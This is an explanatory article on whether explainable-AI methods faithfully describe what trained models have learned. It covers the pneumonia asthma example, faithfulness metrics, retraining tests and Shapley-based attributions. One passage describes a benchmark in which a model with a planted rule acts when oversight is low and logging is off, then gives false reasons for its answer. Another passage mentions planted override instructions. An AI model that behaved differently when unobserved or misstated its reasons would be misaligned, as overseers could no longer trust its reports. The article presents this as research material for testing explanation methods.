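# Can Explainable AI Give Faithful, Readable Accounts of What Models Have Learned to Assume?

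## What is a learned assumption, and what would a readable account of it be?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to explain the outputs of trained models in terms a person can follow. Such explanations are needed because programmers do not write the rules a trained model follows. They choose its general form, and an automatic procedure called training then adjusts it until its outputs fit a set of examples. During training, the model comes to rely on regularities that nobody wrote down and perhaps nobody noticed. A learned assumption is a regularity of this kind, and the model produces its outputs as if it held, whether or not it does in the world.

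### The asthma rule

A well-known example comes from a large research project in the mid-1990s, which tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate models were neural networks, whose workings nobody could read. On one set of records, a neural network scored 0.86, while logistic regression, an older and simpler statistical method, scored 0.77. On this scale, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking of patients by risk scores 1.

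The project also tried a system that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules, and one of them was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. The rule matched the records, even though doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor for pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than the rest. Caruana (2017) gives this explanation more tentatively in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, as what doctors thought probable when the team asked them. The doctors also guessed that asthmatics notice trouble with their breathing early and seek help sooner. Neither account reports a test of the explanation.

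Ordinary testing could not expose the pattern because it was real. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that a model gains accuracy on the test set by predicting lower risk for asthmatics, since the test patients come from the same records. The prediction would even be right for an insurer setting money aside. But it could be fatal if a hospital used it to decide whom to send home, because the low death rate depended on care that the hospital might then withdraw.

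The project dropped the neural networks and used logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but stored it in a single number, which the team could change from negative to positive or set to zero. They knew of ways to repair the networks too, but worried about similar patterns they could not see. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive care and so would look safe to send home. The worry had some basis. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a model built to be readable on the project's records of 14,199 patients. It showed the asthma pattern again, and it also lowered the predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had not recognised. Caruana's team suspects that aggressive care explains these patterns too.

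However, nobody found the asthma rule by inspecting a neural network. The researchers reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up the pattern, the more accurate networks must have too. They were probably right, since two other kinds of model also found it, but this is an inference about the networks from what other models learned.

### What comes from the data and what comes from the processing

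Some of what these models learned was already in the records. The records covered only adults diagnosed with pneumonia, so a model could not learn about anyone else from them. The labels recorded whether each patient died or survived under the treatment they received, which is not what a doctor wants to know before choosing a treatment. Asthma and intensive care happened to occur together. The dataset also had a zero wherever staff had not taken a measurement or had assumed it to be normal. Most patients have a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a test that can reveal kidney damage, and the readable model lowers their predicted risk, presumably because doctors seldom order the test for people who look well. For heart rate, 91% of patients have a zero, and none has a recorded value between 40 and 120.

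Models can learn different assumptions from the same records because their processing differs in which cues it uses and how it combines them. The rule learner formed no rule about chest pain, while the readable model of 2015 lowered the risk for it. Logistic regression gives each feature one fixed weight, so unless somebody first cuts age into bands, the model has to assume that every extra year adds the same amount to the risk score. The readable model could fit a curve, which showed risk staying flat up to about age 50, climbing steeply from 66 to 90 and then levelling off. It could also consider features in pairs, and it found that cancer adds most to the risk of the youngest patients. A model without such pairs has to assume that cancer adds the same amount to the score at every age, whatever the records contain.

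An oddity in the data has no effect unless a model's processing picks it up, so the two sources are hard to separate in practice. For instance, deleting the asthma column may not remove the assumption. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a feature and retraining changes the contributions of correlated features. Studying the dataset can reveal that asthmatics in it died less often, but one has to examine a given model to find out whether it relies on that pattern, and through which features.

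### Why the numbers themselves explain nothing

Logistic regression is small enough to show how an assumption gets into a model. It computes a score

$$s = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots$$

where each $x$ is a feature of the patient (asthma counts as 1 if present and 0 if not), and it turns the score into a probability of death, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The numbers $b$ and $w_1, w_2, \dots$ are the parameters. Training starts from arbitrary values, computes $p$ for patients in the records, compares the results with what happened to them, and shifts each parameter a little in the direction that would have made the predictions less wrong. Then it does this again, many times over. Because asthmatics in the records died less often than their other features would suggest, the shifts push the asthma weight below zero. Suppose it settles at −0.5 (an invented figure). A patient whose score would otherwise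 be −2.2, which is a risk of 10% and close to the average in these records, now has a score of −2.7 and a risk of 6.3%. No programmer typed in that asthma is protective.

A neural network chains together many sums of this kind. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own parameters, adds the products, passes the total through a simple function and sends the result, called an activation, to further units. Training fixes the parameters, but the network computes new activations for each patient.

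Printing out the parameters works for logistic regression because the asthma weight multiplies something that has a name. Deep inside a network, a parameter multiplies the output of a unit that has no name. Asthma affects the predicted risk through many paths at once, and some of them may raise or lower the risk depending on the patient's other features, so there may be no single number that a doctor could find and correct. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a general trade-off between completeness and readability. The whole model together with its training data might count as a complete explanation, but no person could understand it, and an explanation that people can understand has to leave things out and so is only approximately correct. Even a model designed to be readable can be too large to read in full. For a second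 task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, Caruana and colleagues' model had more than 4,000 terms. Instead of going through them all, they showed the six that added most to the predicted risk for each of three patients.

### Kinds of explanation, and two ways of judging them

A local explanation accounts for a single output, as the six terms for one patient do. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over a range of inputs, as the curve of risk against age does. Learned assumptions are global, so anyone who has only local explanations must generalise from individual cases, and may generalise wrongly.

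If people can read a model directly, its explanation is built in. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run after training, often a second, simpler model that imitates the first. This procedure may misrepresent the model, so the field needs the term faithfulness, which Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) define in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* as how accurately an explanation represents what the original model computes. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

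An account of a model can be faithful or plausible without being both. The asthma rule was faithful to the system that had learned it, but the doctors found it medically implausible. Suppose the same doctors had instead seen a post hoc explanation that a patient was at low risk because she was young and had a normal temperature. They would probably have accepted it. If the prediction had depended mostly on the asthma entry, they would have accepted a false and dangerous account of the model. Researchers sometimes settle for plausibility. Layer-wise relevance propagation is a method that divides a prediction among the parts of the input, and Mattioli and colleagues observe that most of the experiments in its original paper were meant to show how good the resulting pictures looked.

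Afroogh and colleagues argue that any simpler post hoc explanation of an unreadable model is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, because a perfectly faithful and complete explanation would duplicate the model. But a short statement can be true of a model without being complete. For example, "for most patients, an asthma entry lowers the predicted risk" leaves out nearly everything about a model, yet it may still be true, and one can begin to test it by changing the asthma entry and watching the output.

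### Where the field came from

Attempts to explain AI systems go back at least to the 1970s, but explainable AI became an organised field through a programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), traces the problem to AI's success. Early systems reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, and they could print a trace of their inferences. The learned models that outperformed them build their own internal representations. DARPA proposed making deep networks learn more explainable features, developing models that are readable from the outset, or experimenting on a finished model from outside to infer an approximate, explainable one. For the last approach, the call even suggests that story generation might serve to "rationalize" plausible explanations, which comes close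 to asking for plausibility alone. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), the intended reader was an expert in the subject at hand who knew little about machine learning. Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* reports that work began in May 2017, with eleven teams building explainable systems and another studying the psychology of explanation. Afroogh and colleagues judge that the programme brought post hoc methods into the mainstream and left readable models as an afterthought.

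### Assumptions as propositions

An assumption is a proposition, something that can be true or false, so a list of concepts is not enough to specify one. Suppose a tool reported that the concepts "asthma" and "risk" were active while the pneumonia network processed a patient. Both could be active whether the network had learned that asthma lowers the risk or that asthma raises it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) makes the same point in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system, he writes, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

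Chalmers therefore wants research to recover propositions, along with the system's attitude to each. The attitude matters as much as the content. A lending system might represent that banks often deny loans to members of some group, either as part of its model of the world or as one of its goals. The useful form of report is therefore "the model judges that P" or "the model has P as a goal". Active attitudes would be in the activations, and standing attitudes, which a system has even when it isn't using them, would be in the parameters. For example, "asthma lowers the risk of death" would be a standing judgement, and "this patient will probably survive" would be an active one.

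The long-term aim is thought logging, Chalmers's term for keeping a running list of a system's attitudes. A toy log for a chess program contains the goal of winning, the judgement (with probability 0.8) that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move. A full log may be impossible, since a system that believes P arguably also believes "P or Q" for every Q, so the log would have to be limited to active attitudes or the most significant ones. Chalmers does not claim that broad and reliable techniques exist. Methods that look for a particular proposition need somebody to name it beforehand, so they cannot find one that nobody anticipated. Sparse autoencoders, a newer technique, produce an open-ended list of what is active inside a model, but the list consists mostly of concepts rather than propositions.

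Chalmers answers the objection that AI systems have no minds, and hence no beliefs, by loosening the notion of belief. A thermostat represents that the room is at 60 degrees and aims at 70, and that description is useful whether or not the thermostat has a mind. This looser notion seems good enough for learned assumptions.

A more serious difficulty is that a model can act on an assumption it doesn't represent anywhere. Chalmers notes that a system may flatter its users without having any concept of flattery. Similarly, a weight of −0.5 makes logistic regression treat asthma as protective, but it is a stretch to say that this one number represents the proposition that asthma is protective. So "the model assumes that P" could mean that some internal state encodes P, or only that the model handles its inputs as though P were true. A hospital deciding whether to use a model needs only the weaker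 claim, which researchers can support by varying the inputs. To support the stronger claim, they would have to find the state and show what information it carries and how the model uses it, because the philosophical theories that Chalmers reviews hold that what a state represents depends on both.

On either reading, an account of a learned assumption has to meet three requirements:

- It must be true of the model in question, which is more than being true of the training data or of another model trained on the same data.
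- The person who has to act on it must be able to read it, and that person may be a doctor with no training in machine learning.
- It must be informative about what that person did not already suspect. A check on the asthma weight alone would have left the chest-pain pattern undiscovered.

The asthma rule of the 1990s was readable and surprising. The project only inferred that the neural networks, which were the models being considered for use on patients, had learned it too.

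## How can anyone tell whether an explanation is faithful?

The pneumonia researchers could have checked an explanation of their logistic regression against the asthma weight, which anyone could read. For a neural network, there is usually nothing to check against. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues observed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), if we knew which inputs mattered to the model, we would not need to estimate their importance. Researchers therefore rely on many indirect tests. In *Unifying VXAI* (2026), Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues sorted measures of explanation quality from 362 publications into 41 groups, but found no consensus on which ones to use.

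Researchers designed most faithfulness tests for two simple kinds of explanation. A feature attribution scores each part of the input, such as a word or a pixel, by how much it supposedly contributed to the output. For images, the scores usually appear as a heatmap, also called a saliency map. A rationale only picks out some parts of the input as important, often those with the highest scores.

### Why a sensible explanation may be false

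Suppose a model correctly labels a photograph as a bird, but the heatmap highlights the branch behind it. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a viewer cannot tell whether the model relies on the branch or the explanation method has misdescribed a model that relies on the bird. A heatmap that highlights the bird looks better, but it could also misdescribe a model that relies on the branch.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation, so human judges end up rating its plausibility instead. Comparing an explanation with words that people have marked as relevant has the same flaw, because people mark the words they think a model should use. When a model makes a mistake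 for a silly reason, a faithful explanation should show that reason, even though it will look implausible.

Jacovi and Goldberg also reject better human decisions as evidence that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the convincing explanations would come with the correct outputs, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model produced those outputs.

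Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. A readable explanation leaves things out, so it will be wrong for some inputs. Critics can thus find a counterexample to almost any method, but this is little evidence of whether the method is good enough to use. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models and tasks, or for particular regions of the input. For example, an explanation of a pneumonia model might be accurate for patients over 50 but poor for younger ones, and a hospital that knew this could still use it for the older patients. This approach requires a way to measure faithfulness, which they leave for the field to develop.

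### Deleting the highlighted words

One way to measure it is to delete what the explanation picks out and see how the output changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of tests for models that classify text, define two scores of this kind. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer on the full text $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted words. Then

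$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \text{ without } r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r \text{ alone})$$

Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.35 without the words the explanation highlights, and 0.80 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the words are removed, 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept, 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, so the words alone nearly reproduce the original output. A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is negative when removing the words makes the model more confident in its original prediction.

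A score of 0.55 means little without a comparison, since deleting any five words from a short review might give nearly as high a score. DeYoung and colleagues therefore ran the same tests on words chosen at random. On one set of film reviews, they deleted between 1% and 50% of the words and averaged the results. Random words had a comprehensiveness of 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.330, compared with 0.187 and 0.093 for words chosen by LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text.

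The same experiment illustrates Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about plausibility. DeYoung's team also measured how well each ranking of words agreed with the words that people had marked as evidence. The network's attention weights, which it uses to combine information from different words, agreed best, at 0.417. LIME scored only 0.280, hardly better than the 0.259 of a random ranking, yet it did best on both deletion tests. A developer who chose the method that agreed best with people would therefore have passed over LIME.

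Jacovi and Goldberg note that deletion tests assume the parts of an input contribute independently, an assumption they do not endorse. It fails when a text contains redundant evidence. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a patient who is both seizing continuously and in shock. Either condition alone makes the model almost certain that the patient needs immediate care. Deleting single words therefore made one condition look less important than it is, while attribution methods that consider words in combination recovered both.

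### Retraining after deletion

Deletion also produces inputs unlike anything in the training data. If a network was trained only on whole photographs, its accuracy may fall on photographs full of grey holes because they are unfamiliar, even if the missing pixels held no useful evidence. To measure how large this effect can be, Hooker and colleagues took ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant colour. The accuracy of a network trained on normal images fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But when they trained new networks on images damaged in the same way, accuracy reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task had survived the deletion, but the original network couldn't use it in that form.

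Their remedy, Remove And Retrain (ROAR), first ranks the pixels of every image with the explanation method under test. The researchers replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour in both the training and the test images, train new networks from scratch, and measure how far accuracy falls. They repeat this with different amounts of pixels replaced, training five networks for each amount. If the method has found the important pixels, accuracy should fall faster than it does when random pixels are replaced.

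A small artificial dataset shows why retraining might be an improvement. Only 4 of its 16 features carried information about the answer, and Hooker's team deliberately ranked the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they deleted features, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they had deleted 75% of the features and started on the informative ones.

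On photographs, three well-known methods that compute importance from gradients did no better than choosing pixels at random. Gradients measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy estimates, did much better.

However, the retrained model is not the one the explanation described. Suppose a hospital's records list asthma in two columns, and the original model uses only the first. A faithful explanation would name the first column. After that column is deleted, the retrained model could use the second and lose no accuracy, so the faithful explanation would get a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the redundant inputs. They argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the deleted inputs were informative to the original model, and that testing many levels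 of deletion should reveal redundancy, because accuracy would drop suddenly once the last copy was deleted.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred heatmaps from several methods without using the model or the image. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

The shape of the deleted areas seems to be responsible. Song and colleagues deleted half of each image in a set of bird photos, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. The retrained networks reached 71% accuracy with scattered pixels deleted and only 28% with the rectangle deleted, although neither kind of deletion used knowledge of a model. Deletion guided by a blurred heatmap removes larger connected patches, so the heatmap's score benefits from the same effect. ROAR measures how much a deletion damages the images'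 information about their labels. That depends partly on what photographs are like, so a better score doesn't by itself show that a heatmap describes the model better.

### Scrambling the model

A more modest question is whether an explanation depends on the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the parameter test, they replaced an image classifier's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until all of them were random. At each stage they compared the new heatmap with the original. In the label test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. It memorised more than 95% of the labels but could only guess on new images. They compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

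Heatmaps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses the network's last image-processing layer, changed substantially in both tests. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, hardly changed in the parameter test, even when every parameter was random. They strongly resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without any training. A heatmap that stays the same when a network loses everything it has learned cannot show what the network had learned to assume.

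Two other methods, integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input, had mixed results. Their heatmaps still showed the outline of a bird after Adebayo's team had scrambled many of the network's layers, so someone judging by eye could easily have mistaken a scrambled network's heatmaps for those of a working one. But the signs of the scores, which distinguish evidence for the answer from evidence against it, became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the scrambling began.

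Passing these tests proves much less than failing them. Plain gradients passed, although they did no better than random pixels in Hooker's retraining test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) reports that heatmaps of random noise easily get high scores because they look different every time. According to the same paper, the test may also reward a heatmap for changing when the scrambling has barely altered the model's output, even though a faithful explanation might not need to change much in that case.

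Failing the test may not be conclusive either. In an ordinary photograph, the main object often determines the label and also supplies most of the edges, so a trained network and a random one may produce similar heatmaps. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its heatmaps differed visibly from those of a random network, so it passed. Adebayo's result still holds for the networks and images in the original study, but it does not mean that guided backpropagation ignores the model on every task.

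### Explanations as statistical estimates

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, want to make comparisons of this kind routine. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested a very large number of locations without correcting for those that would pass by chance.

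Méloux and colleagues got the same kind of result with BERT, an older language model. They gave it random parameters and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some of its activations correlated significantly with whether the sentence was positive or negative, even though the model had learned nothing. A small classifier trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance. A standard correction for multiple tests should remove the false correlations. The harder cases are results that are clearly better than chance but no better than the same method gets from an untrained network. The team cites reports of such results for many methods, including sparse autoencoders.

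They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, inferred from limited data and possibly wrong. Researchers should report its uncertainty and test it against a definite alternative, such as an untrained network. For example, a researcher could compute a score for the trained network and for 20 copies with random parameters. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would have only a 1 in 21 chance, or just under 5%, of scoring highest. Scrambling a single block of layers, or using a half-trained copy, would test narrower claims about where the effect comes from and when it appeared.

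Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network a low bar. Their larger worry is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same evidence equally well. In their framework, an explanation $e$ is a simplified model that has to answer questions $q$ about the network, such as what the output would be if a certain activation were zero. Its error is the average disagreement with the network,

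$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D(\text{the network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two answers are. If exactly one explanation has the lowest error, the evidence identifies it. Often there are many.

Redundancy inside the network is one reason. Suppose a pneumonia network lowers the predicted risk for asthmatics through two separate paths, and either path alone is enough. One explanation attributes the lower risk to the first path, and another attributes it to the second. If the only experiment is to keep one path and block everything else, both explanations predict the output perfectly, and repeating the experiment on a million patients would not separate them. A researcher would need a different experiment, such as blocking each path in turn and then both together. Where no available experiment can decide, Méloux and colleagues want researchers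 to report every explanation that still fits, instead of whichever one their method happened to return.

Some researchers object that a network implements one particular algorithm and that an explanation should identify it. Méloux's team replies that these researchers would still need evidence that singles out that algorithm. The team admits that its framework lets the researcher choose the questions, the permitted forms of explanation and the measure of error, and that a researcher could choose them to favour a preferred result. The only protection is that readers can see the choices.

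### Planting a known rule

Another approach is to build a model that follows a known rule and test whether an explanation method recovers it. This provides a correct answer to check against, which ordinary models lack, but only if the model really does follow the rule. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the right answer in the data from those that influence the model's prediction. If a model has learned a spurious pattern, a faithful explanation should report it.

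Different models can fit the same data equally well while relying on different features, so an ordinary model trained on artificial data generated from a known rule may not rely on that rule. For this reason, *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that the known answers are trustworthy only if the researchers also build the model by hand.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to produce a suitable model. Researchers can translate a simple program directly into a network's parameters, so that the network carries out exactly that program. Or they can train a more conventional network under constraints that force it to follow a mechanism chosen in advance.

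*Pando* (2026) tests explanation methods on models that may give false reasons for their answers. In one scenario, a model with a planted rule receives ten facts about a request. In the illustrated case, the rule leads to the answer "yes" because oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. The model may state those reasons truthfully, or it may cite the user's authorisation and trust score and the complexity of the request, which played no part. Because the researchers know the rule, they can tell whether an explanation method recovers it even when the model's stated reasons are false.

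If researchers only instruct a model to follow a rule, they have to confirm that it does. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* tested five models with planted instructions meant to override their usual decisions. The smallest model followed them 33.7% of the time. An explanation that left out the planted rule would usually have been right about that model, so the study compared explanation methods only on cases where the model had followed the rule.

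Of these tests, planting a rule shows most clearly whether a method works for a particular model. If the method misses a rule that is certainly there, quirks of the data can't explain the failure. A method that passes may still fail on other models, because a program translated into parameters may sit in a few distinct places, whereas ordinary training can spread a regularity over many redundant paths.

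### Whether the metrics agree

Each test has known faults, and the tests can also disagree about which explanation is more faithful. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. For any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure called infidelity, there are cases in which they rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

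For example, suppose the model gives "immediate care" a probability of 0.90 for the patient with a seizure and shock (all figures here are invented). Explanation A highlights the whole sentence about the seizure. That sentence alone yields 0.88, so sufficiency is an excellent 0.02. But deleting it only lowers the probability to 0.87, because the model still has the sentence about shock, so comprehensiveness is only 0.03. Explanation B highlights one key word in each sentence. Those two words alone yield 0.60, for a sufficiency of 0.30, and deleting them lowers the probability to 0.50, for a comprehensiveness of 0.40. A therefore scores better than B on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness.

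Infidelity uses an attribution's scores, not just which words it selects. If an attribution gives two words scores of 0.3 and 0.2, it implies that removing both will lower the output by 0.5. If the output falls by only 0.1, the squared error is (0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.16. Infidelity is the average of these errors over many changes to the input, so lower is better.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts are not necessarily measurement errors. The phrase "accurately represents the model's behaviour" doesn't specify which altered inputs to compare, what response counts in the explanation's favour, or how to combine the results. Explanation A is a good answer if someone asks what evidence would have been enough, but a poor one if they ask what the decision depended on.

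Faithfulness metrics agree more in some studies than in others. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues, who found that popular faithfulness metrics correlate weakly, and that the method ranked highest by one is often ranked lowest by another. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) compared 13 explanation methods using 17 metrics on models that process documents. They found moderate to strong agreement among several of the faithfulness metrics, but judged two metrics, infidelity and monotonicity, unreliable. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes turning an explanation into a predictor and measuring how well it reproduces the model's output. When this measure was used to rank methods for the same model and data, its rankings had a correlation of 0.45 with those of an established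 faithfulness metric, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Explanation methods and the metrics used to judge them are not always independent. In the document study, the method judged most faithful overall was occlusion, which hides parts of the input and records the change in output. Many faithfulness metrics do much the same thing, so part of occlusion's advantage may come from resembling the test. A similar worry applies to *Learning for Highly Faithful Explainability* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which reports a proof that one explanation can be optimal under ten faithfulness metrics at once. This is compatible with Shanklin's result, because metrics can agree on the best explanation and still rank the rest differently. But Guo's team uses the theory to train a system that produces explanations, then judges the system by those same metrics. Good scores would show that the training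 worked, but they would be evidence of faithfulness only if the metrics are right.

For some uses, the setting narrows the choice of test. In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan must state the principal reasons, and those reasons must reflect the actual basis of the decision. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure that an American bank had proposed for selecting these reasons with feature attributions. They found that the legal setting justified some of the procedure's design choices but not others. Until someone settles the others, two competent auditors could disagree about whether the reasons in the same refusal letter are faithful.

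## Do scores for input features show what a model relies on?

A bank that wants to explain its refusals with feature attributions can choose from several methods, of which the best known include LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. These methods define a feature's score differently, and people often use the scores to answer questions the methods do not address.

### How the methods compute a score

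To explain a pneumonia patient's predicted risk, LIME makes many altered copies of her record and runs the network on each one. It then fits a linear model that predicts the network's outputs from the features, in which the copies closest to her real record count most. The linear model's weights are the feature scores.

LIME's scores depend on how much the copies differ from the original. In Caruana's readable pneumonia model, risk stayed flat up to about age 50 and climbed steeply after 66. If a network had learned the same curve, LIME would give age a weight near zero for a 45-year-old when the copies stayed within three years of her age, and a positive weight when they ranged over 40 years in either direction. Both weights would describe the network accurately, but over different age ranges.

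SHAP uses the Shapley value, which game theorists invented to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. Suppose somebody reveals the patient's features one at a time. Before the first, the best estimate of the model's output is its average over all patients, and each new feature shifts the estimate. The size of the shift depends on which features came earlier, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order. The score of feature $j$ is

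$$\phi_j = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $S$ runs over all sets of features that leave out $j$, and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, could compute exact values for a dataset with seven features (128 subsets), but estimated them from 3,000 samples for one with 20 features (more than a million subsets).

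Integrated gradients needs a baseline, an input chosen to represent the absence of evidence, such as an all-black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$, measures at each small step how steeply the output rises with each feature, and adds up these slopes:

$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,dt$$

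For example, suppose the model computes $x_1 \times x_2$, and both features go from 0 to 1. The slope for $x_1$ equals the current value of $x_2$, which averages 0.5 along the way, so $x_1$ gets a score of 0.5. By symmetry, $x_2$ also gets 0.5, and the two scores add up to 1, the total change in output. The slopes at the end point alone would give each feature a score of 1.

Following the whole path also helps when a curve flattens out. Caruana's risk curve levelled off after 90. In a network with the same curve, the slope for age would be close to zero for a 95-year-old, even though her age has greatly raised her predicted risk. A path that starts from age 50 crosses the steep part of the curve, so the score includes that rise.

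### When one feature copies another

The Shapley formula doesn't specify how to compute $v(S)$. A model needs a value for every feature, including those outside $S$. The interventional version of Shapley values fills in the missing features with values from the data, regardless of the features in $S$, while the conditional version uses only values that are likely given the features in $S$.

Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, which is an exact copy of $x_1$ in the data. Both features average 0, and both equal 1 for the input in question. The expected outputs are:

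| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two features can be revealed in either order, so each score is the average of two shifts. In the interventional column, revealing $x_1$ always raises the estimate by 1 and revealing $x_2$ never changes it, so the scores are 1 and 0. In the conditional column, whichever feature comes first raises the estimate by 1 and the other adds nothing, so the scores are 0.5 and 0.5. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that both answers are valid. The interventional scores describe the model, which uses only $x_1$, while the conditional scores describe the data, in which the two features carry the same information.

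Chen and colleagues show the same thing with a health survey of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. The interventional score for body mass index was zero, as it should be for a feature the model never receives. The conditional score was not zero, because body mass index correlates with features the model uses. They point out that conditional scores could help reveal whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers removed, but acknowledge that a simple check of correlations could show that too.

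Conditional scores are also useful to people who care more about the data than the model. Chen's team simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000 and trained a model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional scores. This is evidence that conditional scores can help biologists choose genes to study, but it provides little evidence about whether the scores describe the model.

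Interventional scores share a weakness with deletion tests. Both require running the model on inputs unlike its training data, such as $x_1 = 1$ with $x_2 = 0$. The name "SHAP" can refer to either the conditional or the interventional version. Its inventors defined it with conditional expectations but approximated them with interventional ones to save computation.

### A feature that only cancels noise

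A feature can also get a large score without carrying any information about what the model predicts. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses an example that Haufe and others devised in 2014. The target $z$ is either 1 or −1. One feature is the target plus noise, $x_1 = z + n$, and the other is the noise alone, $x_2 = n$. On its own, $x_2$ doesn't help predict $z$, but subtracting it from $x_1$ removes the noise, so the best model is $x_1 - x_2$.

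Suppose $z$ is 1 and the noise is 3. Then $x_1$ is 4, $x_2$ is 3, and the model correctly outputs 1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives $x_1$ a score of 4 and $x_2$ a score of −3, as do interventional Shapley values if both features average zero. Someone who saw the −3 would probably conclude that a high $x_2$ is evidence against $z$ being 1, when it is no evidence either way.

Statisticians call a feature a suppressor variable if it is unrelated to the outcome but helps a model correct for variation in another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a good model might use age to correct for this. If the correction gave age a negative score, a doctor could wrongly conclude that the disease is rarer in older people.

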